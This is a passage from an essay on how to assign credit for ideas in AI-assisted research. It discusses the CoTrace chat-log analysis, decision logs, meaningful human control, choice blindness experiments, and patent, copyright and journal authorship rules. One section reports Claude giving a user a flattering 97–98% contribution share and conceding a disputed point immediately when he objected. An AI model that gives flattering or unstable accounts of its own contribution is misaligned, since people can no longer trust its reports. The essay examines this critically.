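The journal could always use the model that was available when the researcher did the work. The score would then stay fixed, but two researchers who had the same thought a year apart could still get different scores. The score would also still measure how hard she was to replace rather than what she contributed. An employer may want to know how hard she is to replace, and some people want to subtract work that AI can reproduce from the credit researchers receive. But who came up with an idea does not depend on what later models can do.

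A common idea that someone reaches independently also scores zero. If "liver?" had already been in the pharmacologist's notebook, the baseline would still contain the explanation, so the method would give her no credit for it. Sharma and colleagues accept that people can have ideas a model would also produce, and they warn against using a high or low score as proof of authorship or to penalise anyone.

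The method can also credit a person with the AI's ideas. A chatbot might suggest something unusual after thirty messages about the pharmacologist's data, or once in fifty attempts at the same question. The suggestion would raise her score because the baseline model, which has only the task description and not her messages, would give it a low probability.

Surprising content doesn't always take much thought. Her proposal might specify 212 patients at a hospital in Leeds, which no model could predict from the task. The inference from the liver to night-shift workers is the cleverest part of the proposal, but a good model may predict it fairly easily. Sharma and colleagues can choose what their software extracts, and they note that this choice reflects what one values as a contribution. If the software extracts claims, it treats the hospital detail and the inference alike.

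### Reading the conversation log

A chat log shows directly who stated something first. Kim and colleagues built a tool, CoTrace, that uses logs to estimate how much each party shaped the goals of a conversation. They describe a goal as an outcome and a set of requirements, each of which the result either meets or does not.

Suppose the pharmacologist returned to the chatbot to work out the protocol for her trial. The protocol is the outcome, and one of its requirements might be a blood sample every two hours. CoTrace uses language models to split the conversation into single actions, such as asking a question or drafting a passage, and to find the action that created each requirement. It then uses a model to assess whether earlier actions contributed to that requirement, either directly, by creating or changing it, or indirectly, by influencing it.

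Direct contributions score up to 5 points and indirect ones up to 3. For example, the chatbot drafts a protocol with a sample every six hours. The pharmacologist sees that this would miss much of the overnight fall and asks for a sample every two hours. Her request scores 5, and if the judging model gives the chatbot's draft 2 points for prompting that request, the chatbot's share of the two-hour requirement is 2/7, or about 29%.

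CoTrace also separates shaping the goal from carrying it out. Kim and colleagues applied it to 638 conversations with commercial chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models did 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the kind of task, and nearly all the work of carrying the goals out.

The models' share was larger for details. In a comparison of three kinds of task, the models introduced 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. As conversations went on, people also stated more requirements that the models had indirectly influenced.

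Kim and colleagues sorted this indirect influence, which can run in either direction, into 11 patterns in four groups. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of indirect influence | How it might happen with the trial protocol |
|---|---|
| One party leaves a wish vague | The pharmacologist says the trial must not exhaust people who work nights, and the chatbot limits clinic visits to one a week |
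| One party produces something that the other builds on | The chatbot drafts a sampling schedule, and she asks for more samples |
| One party reveals a problem | The chatbot notes that some workers change shifts every week, and she excludes them |
| One party steers the conversation | The chatbot offers three ways to measure the body clock, and she chooses one |

They then sorted by hand 30 requirements that users had stated under an AI's influence. In 60% of these cases, the user was responding to something the AI had produced. A person correcting a draft can easily overlook this kind of influence because she is using her own judgment, but the draft determined which questions she had to judge.

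How much the AI contributes also depends on how specific the user's prompts are. In simulations where an AI model played the user, the assistant introduced about 31% of the requirements under normal conditions and 70% when the simulated user gave only vague directions. Researchers who leave the details open will therefore probably have more of the AI's choices in their plans, even if they set the overall direction.

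### Do people accept what the log shows?

Kim and colleagues also asked ten people to plan one trip with a language model and another with a human partner. Participants rated their own and the model's contributions on a five-point scale, then looked at CoTrace's analysis of the conversation and rated them again.

Participants' average rating of their own part in carrying out the task fell by 1.8 points, while their rating of the model's part rose by 0.5. Nine of the ten said the tool had shown them something they hadn't noticed, and one said of the plan, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

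Their views on who had shaped the goals changed less consistently. Ratings of how much the model had shaped them changed by 1.6 points on average, but some rose and others fell. The mean rating dropped by 0.4, so CoTrace didn't simply lead people to credit AI with a larger contribution.

The study had only ten participants and no independent record of the true contributions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have anchored on the scores they saw. The study shows that such an analysis can change people's minds, but it can't show that their second answers were more accurate.

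People can largely agree on how a student used AI and still disagree about how much credit the student deserves. In a separate test, two graduate students acted as teaching assistants and examined the logs of two students who had used ChatGPT for an assignment. The assistants found broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave one of the students a mark of 0, while the other kept that student's original mark of 100.

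### How far to trust the AI judges

CoTrace uses language models at almost every stage. A small OpenAI model splits the messages into actions, and GPT-5.2 makes most of the other judgments. When Kim and colleagues checked samples by hand, the models were more than 90% accurate at identifying goals, identifying requirements and labelling influence. If each of these three steps were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 73% of the time.

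The hand checks are also more convincing for origin than for influence. A checker can read the chat and see who first asked for a blood sample every two hours, but the chat doesn't show what the pharmacologist would have done without the chatbot's draft. If the checker agrees with the judging model about influence, this shows only that the checker also finds the connection plausible.

If she had decided on two-hour samples before opening the chat but hadn't mentioned it yet, the log would look the same, and CoTrace would still give the chatbot its 2 points. CoTrace's percentages, like the Shapley shares, also depend on a choice of rule. CoTrace caps indirect contributions at 3 points and direct ones at 5, and nothing in the log determines those limits.

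### Ideas that CoTrace or the log can miss

CoTrace may leave out the chatbot's most important contribution to the pharmacologist's hypothesis, which was an answer to her question. CoTrace's instructions tell the judging model not to count content or advice as a requirement, and to treat supplying requested information as carrying out a goal, so the liver explanation would probably count as execution, like formatting a table. The 11% to 26% figure is the models' share of goal-shaping, and their share of the ideas could be much larger.

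CoTrace also counts only goals and requirements that someone states. AI agents, which can use software tools and take several steps by themselves, often act without announcing their decisions. In simulations, assistants directly contributed to 24.5% of the requirements when they could act silently and 42.9% when they had to send a message before using a tool. Kim and colleagues conclude that a chat setting leads assistants to shape goals more. That may be true, but an agent that silently chooses a statistical method has also shaped the research, and CoTrace would miss that choice because no one stated it as a requirement.

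Logs also leave out whatever happens outside the chat. If the pharmacologist typed her night-shift prediction into the chat after her week with the blood data, the log would show that she stated it first, but not the work behind it. The log would look the same if a colleague had suggested the prediction over lunch or if she had copied it from another chatbot.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If she had written "liver?" in her notebook a month before the chat but never mentioned it, the log would make the chatbot look like the sole source. A log records the order in which the two parties stated ideas. That order is strong evidence of origin only if neither party began the conversation with unstated ideas, and researchers nearly always have some.

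Even so, the log is better evidence than the manuscript for the question the journal asked. It would contain the chatbot's list, with the liver last, unaffected by her memory or later rewriting. An editor could read that part in a minute without any scoring system.

### Asking the chatbot for a percentage

A researcher with a long log and no special software might ask the chatbot how much it contributed. In *Who Wrote This?*, the blogger mohammedraei describes doing this after a conversation with Claude that produced what he considers an original argument in his field. Claude estimated that he had made 97% to 98% of the intellectual contribution. When he objected to one point for which Claude had claimed credit, Claude conceded it immediately.

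He may well deserve most of the credit. He says he had been developing some of the ideas for years and had put one of them into a draft for publication long before. But Claude's figure adds almost nothing to that account, because Claude knew only what he had typed about those years of thought and had not compared the conversation with what he would have written alone.

mohammedraei also mentions no rule for dividing ideas that depended on both parties. Claude could produce a number without one, because a language model can complete a sentence about percentages as easily as any other. The decimal-like precision of "97–98%" comes from the form of the answer. Another run, or a question that began "how much of this was really yours?", might have produced a different figure.

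Claude's quick concession is a further reason for doubt. Training favours chatbot replies that people like, and people tend to like being told that their ideas are their own. Either Claude's first answer was wrong, or Claude gave up a correct answer because he objected. If Claude's answers change whenever someone disagrees, they are not reliable evidence of who contributed what.

His essay also says that Claude's way of putting things sharpened his thinking and led him to new points, which Claude then developed. Those points would count as his because he came up with them, yet he says the result was not quite what he would have produced alone. A 2% or 3% share for Claude doesn't show how much of the argument depended on that exchange.

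## Do moments of human decision make an idea the researcher's own?

The journal would see from the saved chat that the chatbot mentioned the liver first. The pharmacologist could accept that and still argue that the hypothesis is hers because of the decisions she made. She chose the question, discarded four explanations, kept one and drew a prediction from it.

Her argument relies on the decision criterion, the proposal that an idea is the researcher's own to the extent that her decisions shaped it. To apply its strongest form, we would search the idea's history for the points where she chose the question, set the standard for a good answer, rejected or changed a suggestion, redirected the work, or decided to stop. If different decisions at those points would have produced a quite different idea, the idea is largely hers, whoever supplied the raw material.

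Germani and Spitale (2026) defend a similar view in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*. They locate creativity in the human ability to frame a question, set a goal and judge whether the result is adequate. They grant that generative AI can suggest material on a scale that earlier tools could not, but hold that the "decisive act" of selecting it, putting it in context and justifying it remains human. They point out that nobody labels a photograph "camera-generated" just because a camera captured the light.

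We credit photographers and film directors largely for their decisions. A photographer chooses where to stand, when to press the button and which frames to keep. A director may neither write the dialogue nor operate the cameras. But film credits name the screenwriter separately, and a director who picks the best take does not become the author of the lines. A camera is also a poor comparison for a chatbot, because a camera doesn't propose explanations. Germani and Spitale themselves say that such tools contribute no creative or conceptual input.

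Decisions are also practical to track, because people can write them down as they make them. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) mentions instructors in Australia who require students to keep a "decision log". For each piece of AI output, students record whether they used it and justify the decision in 50 to 75 words.

### From any choice to a new direction

On the weakest version of the criterion, any choice is enough to make an idea the researcher's own. The pharmacologist would meet it even if she never opened her data and kept the liver explanation because it sounded right, since she chose it from five. But choosing an explanation is different from developing it, however many choices she makes. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, an essay on authorship and generative AI, notes that a person can type many prompts, regenerate the output repeatedly and make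 the final selection while working mostly within the possibilities the system provides.

A more demanding version counts only choices made for reasons the researcher can state. Tao and colleagues tested the effect of requiring reasons in a data science course at an American university. Each of 129 students wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. The team had deliberately made four of the suggestions bad. One brought in an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write down why.

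Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones, while those who didn't have to give reasons accepted 65% and 81%. Having to state a reason therefore improves decisions, and it didn't lead students to reject everything. But students still accepted two in five flawed suggestions after writing a justification, and many of the justifications were superficial, so a stated reason is some evidence of judgment, but not very strong evidence.

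A researcher can also have good reasons that made no difference. Suppose the pharmacologist had kept the liver explanation because it sounded right, designed her trial, and looked at the blood data only when a colleague asked about the gut. She could then have defended her choice well, but only with reasons she found after making it. A stronger version of the criterion excludes this case by requiring that her reasons changed what followed. In the original story they did, because if blood levels had peaked lower in the evening, she would have kept the gut explanation and probably never thought about night-shift workers.

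The strongest version requires the researcher to take the work in a direction the system had not offered. The night-shift trial meets this requirement, but the liver explanation does not, however carefully she checked it. This version is close to a test of where the idea came from, and it works badly in some cases. Suppose she had thought of night-shift workers while reading the chatbot's reply, and then found the same trial in its last line. Her thinking would have been just as good, but the trial would no longer count as a new direction.

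### Meaningful human control

The idea that a person's reasons must make a difference has a well-developed theory behind it, from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted humans to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but few could say exactly what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They agreed with others in the debate that a person's presence in the process is not enough. For example, an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack but has little control.

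Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. They take the term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held roughly that someone knows a thing only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Similarly, a system tracks people's reasons only if it would have behaved differently had those reasons been different.

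One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the snow in the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

Researchers can make the same kind of mistake with a chatbot's suggestions. Good suggestions usually read well, so a researcher who keeps whatever reads well will look discerning until a bad suggestion reads well too. The experiment by Tao and colleagues can give a rough measure of how well students told sound suggestions from flawed ones. Students who gave no reasons accepted sound suggestions at a rate only 16 percentage points higher than flawed ones. Among students who gave reasons, the difference was 45 points.

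The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. In the same way, if the pharmacologist lets the chatbot choose the dose for her trial, she is responsible for the dose.

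This theory needs some changes before it can be applied to ideas. It concerns responsibility for what a system does, and the reasons a system tracks may be its designers' or lawmakers' rather than its user's. A chatbot that tracked its developer's reasons might be under meaningful human control, but that would not make the liver explanation the pharmacologist's own.

### Cao's four conditions

Cao applies the theory to individual creators and revises the tracking condition. The original condition suits people who know what they want before they start, but creators often find out what they want by reacting to what they see. Cao therefore thinks authorship can't depend on who had the initial idea or wrote the first prompt.

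Whether an idea is the researcher's own can't depend on how closely the system followed the prompt. If a user asks for a cat in boots and gets a picture of one, the system has done exactly what was asked. But the user gave no reasons for the colours, the style or the cat's expression, and the system's defaults may have settled all of them.

Cao calls the revised condition "dynamic-reflexive tracking" and divides it into four:

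- The creator's reasons can form and change during the work. The pharmacologist had no view about the cause when she opened the chat, and formed one from her blood data.
- She takes up these changes on reflection, by assessing them and accepting, rejecting or rethinking them. She doesn't have to put everything into words. A sense that "something is wrong here" can count if it shows consistently in what she rejects and revises.
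- The changes affect where the work goes. Once she had reason to suspect the liver, she began to think about the body clock.
- She can refuse what the system offers, her refusal affects what comes next, and she can start in a direction the system has not proposed.

Cao also keeps a minimal form of tracing, which requires an identifiable person who understands what the AI did in the work and can answer for the key choices.

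The pharmacologist meets all of these conditions, but it is less clear what the third one requires. Suppose the chatbot drafts the protocol for her trial, and she checks every line against her experience and finds nothing to change. Cao says that changes in a creator's reasons must make an actual difference to the work. She fails that test, because her reasons changed nothing in the protocol. Elsewhere, Cao asks whether her reasons made a counterfactual difference. She passes that test, because she would have corrected a dangerous dose if she had found one.

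The counterfactual reading is the better account of control, since a careful person shouldn't lose control merely because there was nothing to correct. But on this reading, an engineer who inspects and approves a new bridge also has control. She decides whether the bridge opens and must answer for it if it falls down, even though somebody else designed it. A person can therefore have this kind of control without having contributed any of the ideas.

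### Questions to ask oneself

Cao turns the conditions into fourteen questions for creators, modelled on those venture capitalists ask company founders. Investors want to know whether a founder understands her own decisions or is following a trend, and what would make her change course. Here are eleven of the questions, reworded for research, with the pharmacologist's answers.

| Question | The pharmacologist's answer |
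|---|---|
| Would I still want to pursue this if I were not using AI? | Yes, she noticed the problem before she opened the chat |
| What do I know that gives me a judgment of my own here? | She studies the drug and has her own trial data |
| Why am I keeping this idea and not another? | Her data rule out the other four on the list |
| What did the AI produce that changed my mind, and why? | It suggested the liver, and blood levels did fall faster overnight |
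| What would I reject even if it looked impressive? | Any explanation that contradicts her data |
| Can I set a direction that the system did not offer? | Yes, the trial in night-shift workers |
| Do I know what the AI suggested, rewrote or restructured? | Yes at the time, but perhaps not eight months later |
| Am I using my own judgment, or following what the AI says people prefer? | She followed her data |
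| Would someone else with a similar prompt get almost the same result? | Probably for the liver, less probably for the trial |
| Did I make the most important decisions, or did the system's defaults? | She chose among the explanations, but the chatbot chose which ones to list |
| Can I explain the three to five most important choices? | Yes |

The remaining three questions are whether AI has made the creator a better judge or only a faster producer, whether her work mainly benefits the platform, and whether it adds anything of lasting value. They are worth asking, but the answers don't help settle whose idea it was.

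Cao's essay says that dynamic-reflexive tracking is "not by itself sufficient" to establish authorship, and that the questions are not a strict test of it. Someone who controlled the work throughout may explain her decisions less well than an articulate person who did not control hers. No one has yet turned the conditions into a measurement and tested it.

Cao writes mainly about art, but decisions in science differ because evidence can settle them. A painter who keeps a patch of blue reveals something about herself, because another good painter might have changed it to red. But if the drug's blood levels peak equally high at any hour, any competent pharmacologist will reject the gut explanation. The better the evidence, the less a decision distinguishes the person who made it. Decisions that the evidence does not settle, such as which question to spend two years on, reveal more about the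 individual researcher.

### The AI wrote the menu and the reasons

One objection to the decision criterion is that the pharmacologist chose from a list the chatbot had written. We can roughly estimate her share using the bits introduced earlier. Choosing one of five equally likely explanations supplies log₂ 5 bits, or about 2.3. The chatbot's nine words about the liver contain 27 bits if we assume, for illustration, an average of 3 bits per word. By this measure, she supplied less than a tenth of the total.

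The best reply is that bits don't measure value. Before she looked at her data, nobody knew which of the five explanations was right. A list of every possible explanation would include the right one but be useless until somebody found out which it was. So her 2.3 bits may have been more valuable than the chatbot's 27.

This reply works for the explanations that were on the list, but not for those that were missing, such as faster excretion by the kidneys. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a harsher case of a choice set up by somebody else. A captain tells a man, Jim, to select one prisoner to be shot, and says he will shoot them all if Jim refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that the responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the choice. The pharmacologist was much freer than Jim, because she could have rejected the whole list, asked a colleague or looked for a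 sixth explanation. How far the objection applies to a researcher therefore depends on whether she used that freedom, and the pharmacologist didn't look beyond the list.

The AI may also supply the reasons for choosing. Suppose the chatbot had told her that equal peaks would rule out the gut. Her decision log would then give a good reason in her own words, but she would have learned it from the chatbot a minute earlier. Cao replies that nobody's reasons are wholly independent, since teachers, peers and markets shape them too. What matters, in Cao's view, is whether she can question, revise or reject the reasons.

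This reply is good when she can check the reasons. Once she has looked at the curves, they are her grounds for rejecting the gut, no matter who told her to look. The reply is weaker when she can't check the reasons, or when she stops checking because the text sounds right. Grawitch, in *Who Owns the Argument?*, argues that experts are vulnerable to stopping in this way. They start with a conclusion they are confident about, ask AI for a case that supports it, and disengage when the draft seems good enough. By then, the draft determines which reasons are emphasised and which objections are answered.

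Grawitch also says a person can regain ownership of such an argument by questioning its assumptions, tracing its implications and revising it until she can attest to its logic and claims. In Grawitch's view, it matters whether she exercises her judgment, not when. That is plausible if ownership means endorsement, but her later work can't change where the argument originally came from.

### Reasons invented afterwards

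The reasons people sincerely give for a choice can also have nothing to do with why they made it. The best-known evidence comes from choice blindness experiments, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped the thing they chose for one they rejected.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting people who said only later that something had seemed wrong, they detected no more than 26%.

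They then explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some of the explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so those features couldn't have been reasons for the original choice.

The effect also occurs with opinions that people presumably care about. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor everyone's email, for example, now appeared to have agreed that they should. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view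 at least once.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a researcher's use of AI. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and chose the better one. 200 times, the page that asked for their reasons showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen, and they missed 91% of these swaps. One participant preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

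But people may notice more than they report. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computer version with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened at swaps even when participants didn't mention them. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong. Participants correctly identified 135 (65.5%) of the 206 swaps they had not reported. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others assumed the mismatches were part of the experiment.

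Participants failed to report or later identify only 7% of swaps with colour photographs, compared with 26% with black-and-white faces. They were also more likely to report a swap when they had been confident of their choice. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, likewise found that people often retain their original judgment. Their 88 participants missed about 41% of changes to their own ratings of faces. When told that some ratings had been altered and asked for the originals, participants gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases.

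These results are good evidence that people know their own choices, but they are less help to a journal that wants to rely on stated reasons. In the colour-photograph experiment by Grassi and colleagues, ten people never reported a swap, and eight of them said they had knowingly given reasons for the wrong picture. An outsider who reads a plausible explanation like theirs can't tell whether the reason came before the choice, even if the person who gave it knows.

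After a week of work on her manuscript, the pharmacologist would notice if someone replaced "liver" with "kidney", but she might not notice if someone changed the blood sampling in a protocol she had approved from every two hours to every three. Her reasons for small decisions like this deserve more suspicion than her reasons for the main hypothesis.

Because researchers can invent reasons, Cao suggests looking at what happened next. If a researcher says that she cared about safety, there should be a point at which that concern made her reject or change something. This is a better test than asking her for an explanation, but it needs evidence from the time, because she could invent the effects as easily as the reasons.

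### Shifted standards and undecided details

Even when a researcher had a real reason for a decision and it changed the work, the AI may have altered the standard behind that reason. Researchers' ratings of ideas vary a good deal over a few weeks, as shown earlier, so a gradual shift in their standards would be hard to see. If the pharmacologist dismisses her colleague's remark about winter because chatbot use has taught her to expect neat mechanisms, her log will still record a human decision made for a clear reason.

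This objection is serious because setting the standard is supposed to be one of the most important human decisions. Cao cites research on AI art suggesting that the public agrees. When a description presented the AI as an agent that evaluated the work in its own way, people moved some of the credit from the artist to the technology's developers, even though the artist had made the final selection.

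The usual reply is that her teachers shaped her standards too, and we don't credit them with her decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw a line at manipulation, where a person's behaviour responds to somebody's reasons but not to her own. A chatbot that taught her to value mechanisms by arguing for them openly would be no more manipulative than her teachers. The case is less clear if her taste changed only because she had read many neat explanations, since nobody gave her a reason she could have rejected. If she asks whether her new standard is a good one, she may judge it by that same standard.

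Details raise a different problem, because perhaps nobody decided them. O'Sullivan writes that a hunch is compatible with thousands of articulations, and that a language model picks one of them by a process unrelated to the writer's judgment. For example, suppose the pharmacologist decides everything important about her protocol but leaves eight details to the chatbot, each with three sensible options. Her decisions are then compatible with 3⁸, or 6,561, protocols, and the chatbot picks one. In chat logs, models supply a large share of the detailed requirements, which suggests that researchers often leave details open in this way.

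Defenders of the criterion can reply that most details don't matter. A director doesn't choose every costume button, and Cao thinks creators can hand over technical execution without losing authorship, as long as they still make the judgments about themes, structure and direction. In a trial, though, technical details can determine the result. With the chatbot's six-hour sampling schedule, for example, the pharmacologist might have wrongly concluded that the liver was not the cause. So the reply works only if she knows which details matter and has decided those herself.

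A chat log may not show whether a researcher considered a choice the chatbot made. If the log contains the chatbot's sampling schedule and no objection from her, she may have considered the schedule and approved it, or she may never have noticed it.

### What a record of decisions can establish

O'Sullivan argues that nobody can falsify a person's later claim that an idea was theirs, and that this flatters the person who makes it. The decision criterion seems open to the same complaint. Suppose the pharmacologist says she would have dropped the liver explanation if her data had gone against it. The data did not, so nobody can observe what she would have done.

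But we do have some evidence. She rejected four other explanations when her data went against them, and a dated notebook could show that each rejection followed the analysis that justified it. Planting flawed suggestions, as Tao and colleagues did, could show how well a researcher's choices track quality in general. Neither method can verify an individual choice that she never wrote down. A log written afterwards is weak evidence, particularly now that a chatbot can fill it with convincing reasons in seconds.

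The pharmacologist's decisions, if recorded at the time, can show that she had control of the project, because it would have gone another way if her data had been different. They can also show that she is answerable for the trial, since she understood the chatbot's part in it and approved the plan. And they support a claim to part of the authorship, much as a director's decisions do, because she tested the explanation, built on it and turned it into a study.

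The chatbot stated the liver explanation first, so her decisions about it, however many she made, can't show that it originated with her. An idea can also originate with someone without any decision, since some ideas just occur to people. Patent law accordingly treats whoever conceived an invention as its inventor.

Her decisions also cannot show that she was free of the chatbot's influence, because much of that influence worked through them. The chatbot affected what she compared, which curves she looked at and perhaps what she considered a good explanation. A decision log would record the four explanations she rejected but not the kidneys, which she never considered because they were not on the list.

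## Where do law, journals and mathematicians draw the line?

Suppose the night-shift trial succeeds, and the pharmacologist wants a patent on a treatment, copyright in her text and her name on a paper. Each has different rules, and none of those rules depends mainly on who first suggested the liver.

### Patents: who conceived the invention?

In the United States, a patent application must name the people who conceived the invention. Courts define conception as forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research. A general goal or a research plan is not enough.

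By this standard, the pharmacologist hasn't conceived an invention yet. The liver explanation describes something that happens in the body, and her trial is a research plan. But suppose she uses the results to design a capsule that releases a third of the dose four hours after the patient swallows it. If she can specify the capsule fully enough for a competent manufacturer to make it, she has conceived an invention.

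The American patent office's current rules, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (USPTO, 2025), treat AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases. AI systems can supply ideas, but only a human can be an inventor, and examiners should reject any application that names an AI system as one.

From February 2024 to November 2025, USPTO guidance for inventions made with AI used the Pannu factors, a test that courts apply when several people may have invented something together. Each person must have contributed significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work. The contribution must also be of some quality relative to the whole invention and go beyond explaining what experts already know. The USPTO still applies this test to human collaborators, but withdrew it for a person working alone with AI because an AI system isn't a person,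 so there are no joint inventors to compare.

An examiner now only has to ask whether the pharmacologist conceived the capsule, not how her contribution compares with the chatbot's. Mukherjee and Chang, writing before the change, wanted the law to treat human and machine contributions alike because nobody can reliably separate them. The USPTO has avoided having to separate them in a simpler way, by giving the machine's contribution no legal standing.

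This does not settle whether the pharmacologist would be the inventor if the chatbot had described the whole capsule and she had read the description and seen that it would work. She would have a definite idea of the complete invention in her mind, but she would have got it by reading. The USPTO cites an 1853 Supreme Court decision about Samuel Morse, which allowed an inventor to take information from books or from conversations with experts. That decision gives her only limited support, because Morse's advisers had not given him a complete telegraph. The USPTO also states that someone who recognises a unique new plant and propagates it is not its inventor unless she also contributed to creating it, with or without AI. If the same reasoning applies to capsules, recognising a good design would not be enough to make the pharmacologist its inventor.

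The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so the pharmacologist wouldn't normally have to hand over her chats. If somebody later disputed her claim, she would need a detailed description of the capsule to prove she had the complete idea. A dated description would be good evidence of that, but it wouldn't show that she had the idea before the chatbot produced it.

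### Copyright: who chose the words?

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Anyone may explain the liver hypothesis in their own words, no matter who thought of it. Copyright depends on who wrote the text or made the picture, and in the United States that has to be a human.

In the leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal court held in 2023 that human authorship is "a bedrock requirement of copyright", and an appeals court agreed (Elmahjub, 2025, *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*). The case was fairly easy because the court found that Thaler had played no part in using the AI to produce the work.

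Jason Allen's case was harder because he tried more than 600 versions of his prompts to make the picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. The US Copyright Office still refused to register it. In 2025 the Office confirmed its general position that prompting alone doesn't give a person enough control to be the author. The Office does protect the human parts of a mixed work. For the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*, it accepted the human-made text and arrangement but not the images, which were made with the image generator Midjourney.

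Elmahjub's better argument for this position is that the model settles much of the expression, such as the lines and colours, and copyright protects expression. Elmahjub also argues that users can't foresee what they will get, because the same prompt can produce very different results. Unpredictability can't be the whole reason, since a wildlife photographer can't foresee what a fox will do either and can still hold copyright in the photo. Allen made hundreds of decisions, so his case also shows that the decision criterion counts for little in American copyright when the decisions are only prompts.

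British law has been more generous. Under a 1988 act, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Allen might well have qualified, although the company that built the image generator could argue that it had made the necessary arrangements too. Britain's Intellectual Property Office has questioned whether the rule properly covers generative AI. When Elmahjub wrote, the government was reviewing the law but had not changed it.

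Copyright protects the wording of a paper rather than its ideas, so the result can be the opposite of what the pharmacologist would expect. If she writes every word of a paper about the chatbot's liver explanation, the text is fully hers. If she types her own night-shift prediction into one prompt and publishes the chatbot's draft unchanged, she probably has no American copyright in the wording.

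### Journals: who will answer for the paper?

Many journals follow the authorship rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Without Writing*, set out the 2019 version, under which an author must do all of the following:

- contribute substantially to conceiving or designing the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data;
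- write the paper or revise its intellectual content critically;
- approve the final version;
- agree to answer for the whole work and help resolve any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

An author can meet the first requirement in more than one way, and doesn't have to have had the idea. The pharmacologist analysed the blood data, so she could meet it even if the chatbot had thought of both the explanation and the trial.

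A chatbot can't be an author under these rules. In 2023, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues wrote in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that a language model could arguably meet two of the requirements, by contributing to the design or analysis and by drafting the text. But it can't take responsibility for the work, and *Nature* and *Science* had already barred language models from authorship for that reason.

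Some scholars would drop this requirement now that AI agents do so much research. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* defends it because someone has to answer for irreproducible data or faked images, and unreliable data could lead a regulator to approve a bad medicine. This is a good reason to require an accountable person, but someone can be accountable for a paper without having contributed its ideas.

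### Is directing a chatbot like being a senior author?

Hurshman and colleagues argue that a researcher can be the author of a paper even if a language model wrote every word. They compare two professors, Smith and Jones. Smith gives a junior researcher called Charlie the basic thesis, a rough structure and some references. Charlie writes a draft, Smith criticises it, Charlie revises it, and Smith checks the result and adds her name as senior author. Jones does the same, but with a language model in place of Charlie. Both professors disclose who did what.

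Smith meets the ICMJE authorship rules, and Jones contributed just as much, so if Smith is an author, Jones is too. Rejecting this conclusion would require changing the rules, and many senior scientists who don't write their own papers would then lose their authorship.

Smith trains a young researcher and Jones doesn't. Hurshman and colleagues accept that this may be a reason to discourage what Jones does, but it doesn't make her contribution to the paper any smaller. They also point out that a human Charlie can answer for his own mistakes, whereas Jones has to vouch for everything the model wrote. If she checks it properly, she may be more of an author than Smith.

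Another objection is that writing is an attempt to communicate, and a language model doesn't intend to communicate anything. Hurshman and colleagues reply that Jones supplies the intention when she reviews the text and accepts it as what she wants to say, which makes it her statement.

The comparison is convincing up to a point, but both professors supplied the thesis, while the pharmacologist did not supply the liver explanation. If a human Charlie had suggested it, she could still be an author for her work on the data, but his name would be on the paper too, probably first, so readers would know the idea might not be hers. When a chatbot suggests it, hers is the only name, and readers will probably assume the idea was hers.

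Hurshman and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which Jones, who worked with a chatbot, is listed as sole author, while Smith, who did the same amount of work, is listed after a co-author, Charlie. They consider this a practical reason to list the model as an author, though they don't commit to a policy. A clear statement of what the chatbot contributed would correct the false impression without implying that a chatbot can take responsibility for a paper.

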